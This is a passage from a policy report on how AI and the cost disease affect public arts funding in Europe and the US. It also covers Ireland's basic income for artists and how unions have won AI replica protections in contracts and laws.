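Germany spent €14.9bn on culture in 2021. Cities and towns paid 39 percent, the states 38 percent and the federal government 23 percent, according to the official summary *Kulturindikatoren* (Statistische Ämter des Bundes und der Länder, 2025). Spending rose from 0.34 percent of GDP in 2015 to 0.43 percent in 2020, according to a country profile (Compendium of Cultural Policies & Trends, 2024). Part of that rise came from emergency pandemic aid while the economy was shrinking.

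German public funding for theater and music grew more slowly than total public spending on culture. It rose from €2.94bn in 2005 to €4.61bn in 2021, according to Deutsches Musikinformationszentrum's *Öffentliche Ausgaben für Kultur nach Kulturbereichen und Körperschaftsgruppen* (2025). Consumer prices rose by a little over a quarter in those years, so the real increase was about 24 percent, or 1.4 percent a year. Other public spending on culture doubled in nominal terms, and the share going to theater and music fell from 37 to 31 percent.

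Britain spends much less on the arts than it did in 2009-10. Hodge's review for the British government, *Arts Council England*, puts public investment in culture at 0.25 percent of GDP in 2022, lower than in any comparable European country except Greece. Between 2009-10 and 2022-23, real spending per person fell 18 percent (about 1.5 percent a year) at Arts Council England, the national body that distributes grants, and 48 percent (about 4.9 percent a year) at local authorities, which still provide about half of all public funding for culture.

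The British government has since started to spend more. Murray (2026), the arts minister, told a parliamentary committee in June about a £1.5bn package, much of it for repairing buildings, and a 5 percent increase in current grants from April 2026. An organization whose grant had stayed level since 2023 is still worse off, because British prices rose by more than 5 percent in the first two years alone.

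In the United States, donors give far more to the arts than the federal government does. In May 2025, President Trump proposed ending funding for the National Endowment for the Arts (Easton, 2025, *Arts investment around the world*), but Congress gave the agency $207m for the 2026 fiscal year, about 60 cents per American. States, cities and counties supply most of the public money, partly through some 4,500 local arts agencies.

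Several other European governments have been cutting arts funding. Austria's federal arts budget falls 6.1 percent in 2026, to €630m, according to *UG 32-Kunst und Kultur 2025 und 2026*, from the Austrian parliament's budget office. Grants to artists and organizations fall 16.4 percent, while the federal museums and theaters receive the same sum as in 2025. In France, regions and départements made the deepest cuts, and live performance was among the hardest-hit fields, according to the Observatoire des politiques culturelles' *Baromètre 2025*. Public broadcasters, some of which run orchestras, have lost 9 percent of their funding in real terms over a decade (EBU's *Funding of Public Service Media*).

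### What moves arts budgets

Government spending on the arts seems to depend mostly on total public spending, though culture has received a slightly larger share in good times. In every year from 1995 to 2023, EU governments devoted between 2.0 and 2.6 percent of their spending to recreation, culture and religion. The share peaked in 2007 and 2008, at the end of a long boom, and was lowest in the late 1990s and in 2020–2022.

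That share may not cover the rising cost of a performance. However, health care and education suffer from the cost disease too, so an unchanged share may mean that funding for theaters kept pace with funding for hospitals. The disease has added a great deal to government spending on other services. Austria's public consumption, which includes health care, schools and administration, was 19.9 percent of GDP. *Growth of public consumption* (2018), by the Vienna think tank Agenda Austria, estimates that it would have been only 16.0 percent without the rise in its relative price. The paper also estimates an income elasticity of 0.85, which means that as Austrians grew richer, their demand for public services rose slightly less than in proportion to their incomes.

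Deficits can hold arts budgets down for a long time. Cineuropa, a film news site, reported that after the 2008 financial crisis, central government spending on culture in 22 European countries fell back to its 2004 level, although those governments were spending about 30 percent more in total than a decade earlier. Local governments' cultural spending held up better, and by then it was twice that of central governments. Péter Inkei of the Budapest Observatory found in *Public funding of culture in Europe* (Compendium of Cultural Policies & Trends, 2019) that public spending on culture in western Europe had still not fully recovered by 2017. The EU's eleven formerly communist members had meanwhile raised the share of GDP they spent on culture.

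Arts grants are easy to cut because few laws require them. Pensioners, by contrast, have a legal right to their pensions, and English councils must provide social care even if their income falls. Cultural spending by those councils fell more than twice as fast as Arts Council England's. Nearly half of respondents to the French survey wanted the law to require local authorities to do more for culture.

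Pensions and health care will compete more with the arts for public money as Europe ages. The European Commission projects that age-related public spending will rise by 1.2 percentage points of GDP between 2022 and 2070, more than twice what EU governments now spend on cultural services.

There is less evidence that the party in power matters. The economist Niklas Potrafke studied the budgets of West German states between 1974 and 2006 and found that right-wing governments spent slightly more on universities and culture, and left-wing governments slightly more on schools. The American proposal to end federal arts funding was partisan, but the sum was tiny, and Congress did not adopt it.

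### A bigger economy with a bigger deficit

If arts budgets depend on the public finances, AI's effect on those finances may matter more to a theater than any software in its office. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) estimated that effect for the EU in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. Their model has a private sector that sells what it makes and a tax-funded public-service sector that provides administration, defense, education, health care and social work.

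In the model, either people or machines do each of a sector's many tasks. Based on the EU's 2023 accounts, the model assigns machines about 54 percent of the private sector's tasks and 22 percent of the public sector's. AI increases both shares, and each newly automated task costs 20 percent less at first. Both sectors hire from the same labor market, so they pay the same wage.

The change in the deficit, before interest payments and as a share of total output, is then

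$$\Delta\,\text{deficit} = (1+\tau_c)\,\Delta s_E - (\tau_L-\tau_K)\,\Delta s_L$$

Here $s_E$ is the share of output spent on public services, $s_L$ is the labor share, and $\tau_L$, $\tau_K$ and $\tau_c$ are the tax rates on labor income, capital income and consumption. EU governments collect 37.0 percent of labor income but only 19.6 percent of capital income, so each one percent of output that moves from workers to owners reduces tax revenue by 0.174 percent of output.

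In the benchmark scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of all private tasks and 2.5 percent of public ones. Labor's share has been falling by 0.1 to 0.2 points a year for decades, so at that pace such a shift would have taken 25 to 50 years. Output grows 12 percent. Wages rise 2.8 percent and capital income rises 23 percent, so labor's share drops by about 4.5 points. Multiplying that drop by 0.174 gives a cost to governments of 0.79 percent of output.

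The cost disease also adds to the deficit through the first term of the equation. Public services depend more on people than other goods do, so higher wages raise their relative price by 1.5 percent. Voters still want nearly as much of them, so spending on them rises slightly as a share of output. This accounts for only 0.09 points of the 0.87-point increase in the deficit.

That result assumes that governments expand public services by as much as people want, which is 11.3 percent in this scenario. If governments instead provide the same school places and hospital treatments as before, the deficit shrinks by 1.54 points, because the economy outgrows the cost of a fixed set of services. Public services could grow 7.3 percent with no change in the deficit.

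Automating the public sector faster does not reduce the deficit if services follow demand. When machines take over 5 percent of tasks in both sectors, the deficit grows by 0.92 points, slightly more than when the public sector automates more slowly. Services get cheaper, but the extra income goes to owners of capital, and the tax that governments fail to collect on it exceeds the saving.

Two other assumptions matter even more. If foreign investors finance all the new machines and pay their tax in their own countries, the deficit grows by 2.9 points whether or not services grow. This seems quite possible for Europe while American and Chinese companies make the leading models. The main result also assumes that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If they only keep up with prices or wages, they shrink by 1.5 to 2.0 points as a share of output, more than enough to cancel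 the 0.87. The rule for indexing pensions could therefore affect arts budgets more than any decision by a culture ministry.

Bastani and colleagues present scenarios, not forecasts, and assume that everyone who loses a job to AI finds another. They do not model culture separately, and the industry classification they use puts the arts in the private sector, so the model does not estimate what a performance will cost. It does indicate how much pressure a treasury might face to find savings. The benchmark increase equals about 0.79 percent of GDP, so abolishing all of a government's cultural services would offset less than two-thirds of it.

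### Does the cost disease make public services unaffordable?

Bastani and colleagues keep tax rates fixed, while earlier economists asked whether the cost disease alone would force taxes up without limit. *The welfare state and Baumol's law* (Paldam, 2009) argues that if a government fixes taxes as a share of income, real public services shrink toward nothing as a share of total real output, and that keeping that share constant means raising taxes forever.

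The first outcome is less alarming than it sounds. For example, a government might spend 20 on public workers in an economy with no capital and a national income of 100. If factories become twice as productive, wages double. National income is then about 200 and the same workers cost 40, so a 20 percent tax still pays for them. The public sector looks smaller next to the increased output of manufactured goods, but the country has as many nurses and musicians as before. In a 2016 article on whether the public sector would "implode", Torben Andersen similarly found that, at a fixed tax rate, public spending stayed a constant share of GDP as manufacturing became more productive.

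Andersen and Kreiner (2016), in *Baumol's cost disease and the sustainability of the welfare state*, added people with different incomes and asked whether a government could keep services and redistribution as they were without making anyone worse off. Their proof starts with a government that raises each person's taxes by as much as higher wages have raised that person's income. Take-home pay at every level stays the same, and so does the incentive to work. In the example above, the government would collect the whole extra 100, spend 20 on its own workers' raises, and have 80 left for better services or lower taxes.

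This shows that the cost disease can't by itself make a theater grant unaffordable. But the proof relies on a tax system that can adjust separately at every income level, and on people with the same income wanting the same public services, which is doubtful for opera. The model also has no capital, so it can't represent the shift of income from workers to owners that causes most of the damage in Bastani and colleagues' estimate. With AI, the old tax rates may no longer bring in the same share of national income.

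Voters also have to want the service at its new price. *Sustainable Social Spending and Stagnant Public Services* (van der Ploeg, 2007) finds that taxes and public employment rise with private productivity if private goods are a poor substitute for public services and some other conditions hold. Otherwise the result is "private affluence and public squalor". This is bad for the arts, because good entertainment at home replaces some evenings at the theater, whereas no consumer good replaces a hospital.

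The effect on budgets can be large. Bastani and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.67 between public services and private goods, so people are fairly reluctant to switch away from a service when it gets more expensive. Suppose the cost of a performance rises 2 percent a year relative to other goods, or 22 percent over ten years. With that elasticity, the share of income that people want to spend on it rises by about 7 percent. If the elasticity for live performance were 1.5, the share would fall by about 9 percent. Nobody seems to have measured this elasticity for subsidized theater, and it could easily be above 1.

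### The subsidy a theater would need

The table below assumes that the $5m a year that fills the invented theater's earnings gap comes entirely from public funds. The first column of numbers shows what the theater would need in year ten under different growth rates. In every row but the first, AI halves the cost of its supporting work. The other columns show the theater's surplus or shortfall under three kinds of grant. One keeps up with inflation, and the other two shrink at the rates at which Arts Council England and English local authorities cut their spending per person after 2009-10.

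| Illustration, year 10, $m in today's money | Subsidy needed | Grant keeps up with inflation (5.00) | Grant shrinks like Arts Council England's (4.29) | Grant shrinks like English councils' (3.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages +3% a year, earnings +1%, no AI savings | 7.40 | −2.40 | −3.11 | −4.38 |
| Wages +3%, earnings +1% | 5.72 | −0.72 | −1.43 | −2.70 |
| Wages +2%, earnings +1% | 4.81 | +0.19 | −0.52 | −1.79 |
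| Wages +3%, earnings +3% | 4.52 | +0.48 | −0.23 | −1.50 |
| Wages and earnings flat | 3.75 | +1.25 | +0.54 | −0.73 |

Four of the five needs look modest. Even the $5.72m that the theater needs with fast wage growth and slow ticket sales would require today's grant to grow by only 1.4 percent a year, about the rate at which German governments raised real funding for theater and music between 2005 and 2021. Before the pandemic, German funding grew a little more slowly, at about 1.1 percent a year. At that rate, the theater would be roughly $0.1m short.

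In the year after the office savings end, if wages and earnings kept growing at the same rates, the theater would need another $0.24m, an increase of about 4 percent. No large western European country in these figures has raised arts funding at that rate for long. After ten years of small increases, the treasury would suddenly face a request for large ones.

In the bottom row, pay stalls. If output still grew 3 percent a year and labor's share of income fell from 60 to 45 percent, the EU's average tax rates on labor and capital would bring in about 23 percent more real revenue by year ten. The theater would need 25 percent less subsidy. But there would also be many voters whose pay had not risen in a decade, and the government would probably put their needs ahead of the theater's.

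The result is similar in Bastani and colleagues' benchmark. A 2.8 percent rise in wages adds about $0.24m to the theater's costs if it makes no savings of its own. A grant that kept its share of output would grow by about $0.6m. If the government then closed its larger deficit by cutting the arts and every public service by 5 percent, the grant would still be $0.35m above its starting level, enough to cover the raises. The theater would be in danger if the government cut the arts more than other services, and the record since 2008 gives it reason to expect that.

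### Would a treasury pay?

Governments start with little room in their budgets. The EU's combined deficit was 3.1 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Eurostat figures in Business Today's *Seasonally adjusted government deficit in Q1 2026 at 3.1% of GDP* (2026), slightly above the 3 percent that EU rules allow each member. AI may enlarge the economy quickly, but governments will have to deal with the people it displaces before most of the extra revenue arrives.

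There is perhaps a three in five chance that public funding for live performance in western Europe will be worth between 5 percent less and 10 percent more in real terms in 2036 than it is now. If the economy grows 2 percent a year or more, funding in that range would be a falling share of GDP. That range would give the invented theater between $4.75m and $5.5m. It could keep its program going if wages grew 2 percent a year, but not if they grew 3 percent while audiences spent only 1 percent more each year.

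Spending seems more likely to fall below that range than to rise above it, since a recession can set arts budgets back for years and a boom raises them only gradually. The forecast is too optimistic if recreation, culture and religion fall below 2.0 percent of EU public spending for the first time since the figures began in 1995. It is too pessimistic if governments start taxing AI profits heavily or tie arts grants to wages by law.

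Tax relief for donors could bring the arts more money without a vote on the culture budget. France's Aillagon Law of 2003 refunds 60 percent of a company's first €2m in donations and 40 percent of the rest, within a limit tied to its turnover. A €100,000 gift to a theater therefore costs the company €40,000. French corporate giving to all causes reached €3.8bn in 2022, 2.7 times its 2010 level. If AI moves income toward companies and their owners, such gifts should grow faster than grants funded by taxes on pay.

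Donors choose where this money goes, and critics in France complain that taxpayers have to match their gifts. The money also tends to go to a few places. In 2017 the Louvre was raising €12m a year under the law, and giving in England is concentrated in London. France has had some success in spreading the money, since 60 percent of its new foundations and endowment funds are outside Paris. Whether the invented theater benefits probably depends on whether it is in a city where AI is making people rich.

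### Ireland's basic income for artists

The Irish government spends 0.5 percent of GDP on recreation, culture and religion, the smallest share in the EU, although the profits multinationals book in Ireland inflate its GDP. Ireland has also gone furthest in paying artists directly. From 2022 the government paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week without requiring them to produce anything in return. It chose them by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants and followed about 1,000 of those not chosen as a comparison group.

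Unlike a theater grant, which pays for performances, the Irish scheme pays for artists' time and lets them decide how to use it. Recipients were chosen by lottery, so the evidence is unusually good. A September 2025 evaluation by the consultancy Alma Economics found that recipients earned over €500 a month more from their art than the comparison group and about €280 less from other work. Artists with second jobs could cut back on them, as one would expect of people who would rather be making art.

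Alma Economics calculated that society gained €1.39 for each euro of public money. The pilot cost about €72m after subtracting extra tax receipts and savings on other welfare payments, and its benefits came to about €100m. Nearly €80m of that was the estimated money value of recipients' improved well-being. Without it, the benefits would cover less than a third of the cost. The €1.39 figure may satisfy someone who thinks governments should pay for artists' well-being, but it shouldn't persuade a finance minister who wants to know what everyone else gained.

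A payment of this kind could offset one of the losses AI is causing. If the invented theater's cast has 30 performers, the $0.5m a year of studio income it stands to lose comes to nearly $17,000 each, about as much as the €16,900 a year that an Irish recipient gets. With the payment, the theater would not have to raise its fees to keep them.

In February 2026 the government announced a successor to the pilot, again with 2,000 places at €325 a week for three years, and planned to start paying recipients before the end of the year. Most eligible applicants will still get nothing if as many apply as last time. The payment has stayed at its 2022 level while wages and prices have risen.

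## Who is asking for protective AI rules, and what have they won?

Ireland's payment helps artists cope as AI changes their market, but most unions of cultural workers would rather change how that market works through protective AI rules. These are laws, contract clauses or funding conditions that limit the use of AI in cultural work, or require that it be disclosed or paid for. Screen actors and screenwriters have won the most detailed rules so far. Freelance writers, illustrators and translators have the clearest measured losses but have won very little.

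### Why losses organize and gains don't

If AI-made background music saved each of a streaming service's 10 million subscribers $1 a year and cost 2,000 musicians $5,000 each, the savings and the losses would both total $10m. Few subscribers would write to a legislator about a dollar, but each musician would have a reason to join a campaign. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

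Even musicians with a lot at stake may not campaign, because each could leave it to the others. Unions get around this with dues, paid staff and the power to stop work. Freelancers mostly lack that power, and American antitrust law generally treats independent contractors who agree on prices as a cartel, so an illustrators' association can lobby or support a lawsuit but can't negotiate a minimum price per picture. Since 2022, the European Commission has been more lenient toward self-employed people who bargain together.

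Protective AI rules have gone more to well-organized workers than to those who have lost the most work. In the index Makridis used, actors are a third as exposed to language models as animators, yet they have the most elaborate AI clauses in the entertainment industry. Translators began losing work to machines around 2010 and have nothing comparable.

### Why stage performers join in

Live performers have been prominent in these campaigns, even though they are hard to replace. Ian McKellen and Judi Dench, who have spent much of their lives on stage, signed an open letter in November 2026 asking the British government for protection against AI replicas. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports that Equity, the British performers' union, organized the letter and that more than 5,000 of its members signed it.

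Many stage actors have a financial reason to support protective AI rules because they also depend on the studio work that AI threatens. The British union Equity represents both stage and screen performers, so its theater members vote, pay dues and campaign alongside the people most at risk. Stage actors in the United States have a separate union, but many also belong to the screen union.

Stage performers also have little to lose by asking for protective AI rules. A rule against cloned voices in advertising adds nothing to a theater's costs, so supporting it doesn't put an actor's stage job at risk. Musicians in particular have reason to doubt that live work is safe, since cinema orchestras seemed safe until 1929.

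Stage performers, however, care much less about AI when they bargain with their own employers. San Francisco Opera's musicians, for example, struck over pay and guaranteed weeks, not AI.

### Producers, developers, audiences and artists who use AI

Film and television producers want lower costs, and the slump in their industry has made this more urgent. The Directors Guild ratified its 2026 contract during a slump that *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* (Ray, 2026) calls historic. In Britain, a government report acknowledged that authorized digital replicas can lower producers' costs and create income for performers, according to *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (EconoTimes, 2026).

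But producers also want some rules on AI. American copyright law protects only work with a human author, so a studio that replaced every writer and artist might be unable to stop others from copying the film. Producers also need to know that using an AI tool won't get them sued. Pact, the trade body for independent British producers, joined a scheme in June 2026 to bring an accredited AI training standard to production teams, according to Televisual's *Pact boards ScreenSkills-accredited AI training scheme* (2026).

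The large studios have interests on both sides, because they own films that developers want for training and can either sue the developers or license the films to them. Disney sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and six months later agreed to license more than 200 of its characters to OpenAI. The Writers Guild's magazine was still urging studios to "come off the sidelines" in September 2026 (Henerson, 2026). A studio that wins a case against a developer, or settles it with a license, has no automatic duty to share the money with the scriptwriters.

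AI developers mainly want to keep access to training material. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that American companies would fall behind China if they couldn't train on copyrighted work. Developers object much less to rules about replicas, and OpenAI and YouTube have both supported a federal bill against unauthorized ones.

Audiences have the largest stake in cheap entertainment, but no organization defends that interest. Their influence comes through what they buy, and in the experiments with real payments described earlier, they did not pay extra for human work.

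Some artists also gain from AI, and those who use it to write grant applications would not want a funder to forbid it. The Directors Guild's terms reflect this divided interest, since directors want protection from AI but also want to be the ones using it. DGA (2026) lists a renewed guarantee that a person must do directors' work, the director's control over AI-generated footage, and a new employer-funded training program.

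### Two earlier fights over substitutes

On August 1, 1942, the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records. Its president, James Petrillo, argued that musicians were helping to put themselves out of work by making records that replaced live players on the radio and in jukeboxes. Record companies had stockpiled recordings. When those ran short, they recorded singers, who were not in the union, with vocal groups instead of bands. President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to end the ban in 1944, but Petrillo refused.

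Decca settled in 1943, and Columbia and RCA Victor followed in November 1944. The companies agreed to pay a small royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians to give free public concerts. Congress outlawed union control of such funds in 1947. After a second recording ban in 1948, the money went to an independent trust, the Music Performance Trust Fund, which still pays for free concerts.

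The union won money from recordings to pay for some live music, but it did not stop recording or get the lost jobs back. By the 1950s, studio players in Los Angeles resented that money from their recordings paid for other people's concerts, and in 1958 some of them founded a rival union. Any fund paid for by AI companies would raise the same choice between paying the workers whose performances a machine copies and paying those it displaces.

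In 2003, Broadway producers and musicians fought over how many musicians a show had to hire. The union contract set a minimum for each theater, 24 to 26 players in the largest. Producers wanted to end the minimums or cut them sharply, and prepared computer-generated "virtual orchestras" so shows could run without musicians. The musicians struck on March 7. Actors and stagehands refused to cross the picket lines, and 18 musicals closed.

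Four days later, after the mayor had brought the two sides together, they agreed on minimums of 18 or 19 players in the largest theaters for ten years. The musicians lost about a quarter of the guaranteed seats but kept a guaranteed minimum. The producers couldn't use a virtual orchestra without a cast, so how much the strike cost them depended on the actors' support for the musicians.

Actors and musicians can still help each other this way in a theater. It is much harder in recorded media, where a studio might one day generate both the actors and the music, so screen unions have tried to settle rules on AI while studios still need their members.

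### What the unions have won since 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days in 2023, and the agreement that ended the strike included terms on AI (DLA Piper, 2023). According to the guild's summary, reposted in Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned*, AI can't count as a writer, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio also can't make a writer use AI, and it must tell writers when material it gives them is AI-generated.

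Screen actors in SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days in 2023. They won a requirement that producers get a performer's consent and pay them when making a digital replica, a computer-generated version of a real performer's body or voice. SAG-AFTRA says it also won a consent requirement for invented performers who recognizably resemble a real one.

The union then extended the idea to other kinds of work. Its 2025 contracts for commercials require producers, in most cases, to give 48 hours' notice before creating or using a replica (DLA Piper, 2025). Producers of television animation must notify the union and bargain when they generate any synthetic voice, including one for a talking animal (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Video game performers were on strike for almost a year before a June 2025 settlement that combined raises of more than 24 percent with rules on consent, disclosure and payment for replicas (Michigan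 Public, 2025).

Musicians have also won contract terms on AI for recorded work. SAG-AFTRA's 2024 agreement with the record companies defines "artist" and "singer" as only humans. That year, the American Federation of Musicians won its first AI protections for film and television scoring, along with better streaming payments.

Hollywood's writers ratified a contract in April 2026, and its actors and directors ratified theirs in June, all without a strike. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the actors' terms. A digital replica now gets the same protection whether a producer scanned the actor or built it from ordinary footage. An actor who supplies a ready-made replica must receive at least a day performer's minimum pay. From July 2027, producers need an actor's consent to dub new productions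 into other languages with a replica.

The contract also bars producers from using an actor's replica during a strike wherever the actor would have had to consent and could have refused to work. The union would lose much of its power if its members' replicas could keep acting through a strike, so this clause also protects the rest of the contract.

Rules on "synthetics" are new and less certain to work. A synthetic is a generated character that clearly seems to be a human performer but isn't recognizable as a particular one and has no human voice actor. Producers state that they don't intend to put one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film compared with both a live actor and a replica of one. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* points out that the two sides did not define the phrase. If a producer says that a synthetic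 bartender saves $5,000, an arbitrator may have to decide whether saving money counts as value to the film.

The penalty constrains producers more than the definition does. If producers break these commitments, the union can seek damages beyond what a human actor would have earned. If damages only equaled the actor's fee, a producer who broke the rule would pay no more than one who followed it, and would save the fee whenever the violation went unpunished.

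The unions won the right to be notified of some licenses that let AI systems train on their members' work. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the Writers Guild, which can ask to discuss the license and any payment for writers. The actors' clause applies when an unaffiliated company pays the studio for the license and the system is available to the public, so a studio that trained a private system on its own films would not have to give notice under it.

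| Agreement | Runs until | Rise in minimum pay over the term | Training AI on members' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild, US film and television | May 2030 | About 11% for most rates | Notice, then discussion on request |
| SAG-AFTRA, US film and television | June 2030 | 12.6% | Notice, then discussion on request |
| Equity–Pact offer, UK film and television | December 2029 | 9% for television, 24% for the biggest films | No explicit protection |

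The writers' main concern in 2026 was health insurance, not AI, by their guild's own account, because lost jobs and rising medical costs had strained the fund that pays for it. The guild secured at least $321m in extra contributions over four years, while its summary gives AI one short paragraph. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), 91.42 percent of the actors who voted approved their contract, but only 19.3 percent of eligible members voted. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, noted that everyone expected ratification, so the low turnout may mean little about how members feel. The union's chief negotiator told The News International that members felt more secure than in 2023 but still had "a very, very strong concern about AI".

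Studios proposed a four-year contract instead of the usual three because they wanted stability. RedShark News' *SAG-AFTRA AI deal* calls the longer term the catch, since actors can't strike over AI until 2030. This could be a serious concession because video generators are improving so quickly that an undefined phrase written in 2026 may have to cover productions nobody anticipated.

British screen actors started later. As of June 2026, their agreement with Pact had no AI terms, according to The Canary (2026), a British news site. In December 2025, their union, Equity, held a nonbinding ballot asking members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure protection. Turnout was 75.1 percent, and 99.6 percent of voters said they would. Pact sent new wording a month later, on the day of the union's deadline, according to BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections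 After Ballot* (2026).

Equity then used the American contract as its benchmark. It sent a delegation to the Los Angeles talks in April, and after the actors there ratified their deal, it said it would accept no less than the "global industry standard", according to the law firm Wiggin. It had meanwhile agreed terms for Welsh-language television that require producers to get a performer's informed consent before digitally recreating or reusing a performance.

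In November 2026, Pact offered Equity, the performers' union, protections for performers' digital likenesses. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) quotes the union's general secretary, Paul Fleming, calling these the best AI provisions in the business. EconoTimes, citing The Guardian, reports that performers would have to approve each project that uses their replica and would be paid for it. Equity also sought a right of consent over AI training but did not get it. The union recommended the offer, and voting closed on November 30.

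In these contracts, employers have agreed to seek performers' consent to use their faces and voices, but have resisted giving them similar control over AI training. A studio can accept having to ask an actor's permission because it was going to hire the actor anyway, but a veto over training would affect the value of its whole library.

### Laws on replicas, labels and training

Unions have also asked for laws because a contract binds only the employers that sign it, not an unknown website that clones a singer's voice.

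American states have moved first. In March 2024 Tennessee, home of the country music industry, passed the ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice as well as name and likeness. California followed in September with two laws that SAG-AFTRA had campaigned for. One voids certain contract terms on digital replicas if the performer wasn't represented by a lawyer or union and the contract didn't reasonably describe the uses. The other restricts digital replicas of dead performers. In December 2025 New York passed a law requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers.

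Federal law has been slower. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Senators introduced it in 2024 and again in 2025, with support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, record companies and some AI developers. Some protections have come without legislation. When OpenAI's video app began producing clips of the actor Bryan Cranston in the fall of 2025, he complained to SAG-AFTRA, and within weeks the company had tightened its controls and issued a joint statement with the union.

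Cultural workers have also helped to stop laws they opposed. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in the US Senate tried to pass a ban of several years on state AI regulation. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to keep laws protecting musicians, such as her state's, abandoned a compromise on the plan, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Child-safety groups and state governments also opposed it, so musicians were not solely responsible for its defeat. President Trump signed an order that December telling federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

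In disputes over AI training, American artists have done better in court than in Congress. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on authors' books without permission because this was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use. The company then agreed to pay authors $1.5bn, about $3,000 a book.

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted to make developers disclose what they had used. The government resisted, and the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 with only a duty to report on AI and copyright. Ministers later backed away from the opt-out plan, so the campaign held off the change it feared most, though it did not win a disclosure rule.

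British performers still have no general right to their own image. They can object when someone copies a recorded performance, but an imitation that copies no recording is much harder to challenge. Equity's letter in November asked the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, to give performers, politicians and the public "personality rights" covering appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. The signatories also accused AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works" (The News International, *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?*, 2026).

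The European Union gave creators an opt-out from commercial text and data mining in 2019, before generative AI was widely known. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. The act also requires labels on deepfakes, with lighter requirements for evidently artistic work. Creators' groups complained in 2025 that the act's detailed rules were inadequate because the summaries are too general to show whether a developer used a particular book or song. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for fair payment when creators' work is used for training.

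### What the public supports

In August 2023, during the Hollywood strikes, Gallup found that 72 percent of Americans sympathized more with the writers and 19 percent with the studios. In the actors' dispute, 67 percent sided with the actors and 24 percent with the studios. The strikes were about pay as well as AI, so these figures measure sympathy for the strikers more than support for any particular AI rule.

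Labels on AI-made work are popular in their own right. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 76 percent of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by AI or by people. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer that year, and 80 percent wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music. When the same people listened to three tracks, 97 percent couldn't tell which were AI-made. Deezer already labels these tracks and benefits if others have to, but it would be hard to dismiss both surveys for that reason.

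The British government's consultation on copyright drew more than 11,000 responses. Among those who used its online form, 88 percent wanted to require developers to get a license in every case, and 3 percent favored the government's own plan. Respondents chose to take part, and campaigners had urged artists to do so, so the figures show how one-sided the organized pressure was rather than what the average voter thought. That pressure probably mattered more to ministers than the average voter's view.

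Survey respondents can support AI labels and licenses without paying anything, and those who want labels may still buy whatever is cheaper. Politicians can therefore expect approval for passing a labeling law and very little anger if they never do. A rule that visibly raised the price of a streaming subscription would be a much harder test of public support.

### The demand for protection to 2031

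Demand for protective AI rules will probably be strongest among voice actors, session musicians and screen actors, because they are losing work, or expect to, and their unions can strike. The first real test will come in spring 2028, when SAG-AFTRA's three-year contracts for commercials end. Advertisers need famous actors less often than film studios do, so they are more tempted by cheap synthetic voices.

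In theaters, disputes are most likely in musicals and dance, because audiences might accept recorded music there. Opera singers and stage actors will keep supporting their colleagues' campaigns while bargaining mainly over pay and weeks of work.

Hollywood's contracts with writers and actors end within two months of each other in 2030. The chance that at least one of the two unions strikes that year is about one in three. AI gives them more reason to strike than they had in 2026, but they will be less sure of winning because studios will be able to finish more work without them. The chance of a strike is lower than one in three if studios use synthetic performers in only a handful of human roles before then.

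Governments that fear losing AI investment will prefer rules that cost AI developers little. The US, the UK and the EU all want data centers and AI companies, and each can point to the others as a reason not to act alone. Replica rights fit this preference because the main developers accept them. Britain has a little under an even chance of having a statutory right against unauthorized replicas in force by the end of 2030, and the United States has about a 30 percent chance of having a federal one by the end of 2028. Another scandal involving a replica of a famous person would raise both figures.

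Compulsory payment for training is harder to win, because the companies that would have to pay are ones governments are trying to attract. The United States and Britain each have perhaps a one in seven chance of requiring it through national legislation by the end of 2031. The EU seems somewhat likelier to act, at around one in four, because its parliament already favors payment and fewer of the leading developers are European. Private licenses and court settlements will come sooner, and publishers, record companies and studios will negotiate most of them. If an American appeals court rules that training on copyrighted work needs permission, AI developers will be the ones asking Congress for a new law.

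Arts funders can act with less resistance than legislatures. A ministry that gives a theater $5m a year can make human performers a condition of the grant without upsetting any AI company. There is about a 60% chance that by 2031 at least one national arts funder in western Europe will restrict the use of AI in place of performers in the productions it supports. A theater that already employs a full cast could easily accept that condition. Funders would meet more opposition if they extended it to posters, translations and office work, where the savings from AI are.

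## What would protective rules do to costs, jobs and subsidies?

How a protective AI rule affects the cost disease depends on whether it holds fixed the hours of work behind a performance, raises the price of machine-made alternatives, or brings in money from audiences and funders. A funder's rule that performers must be human would cost the invented theater nothing, but by year ten a ban on AI in its office would make it spend $1.52m a year more than it needed to.

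The table assumes wages grow 2 percent a year and earnings grow 1 percent. If AI halves the cost of supporting work, the theater's gap in year ten is $4.81m.

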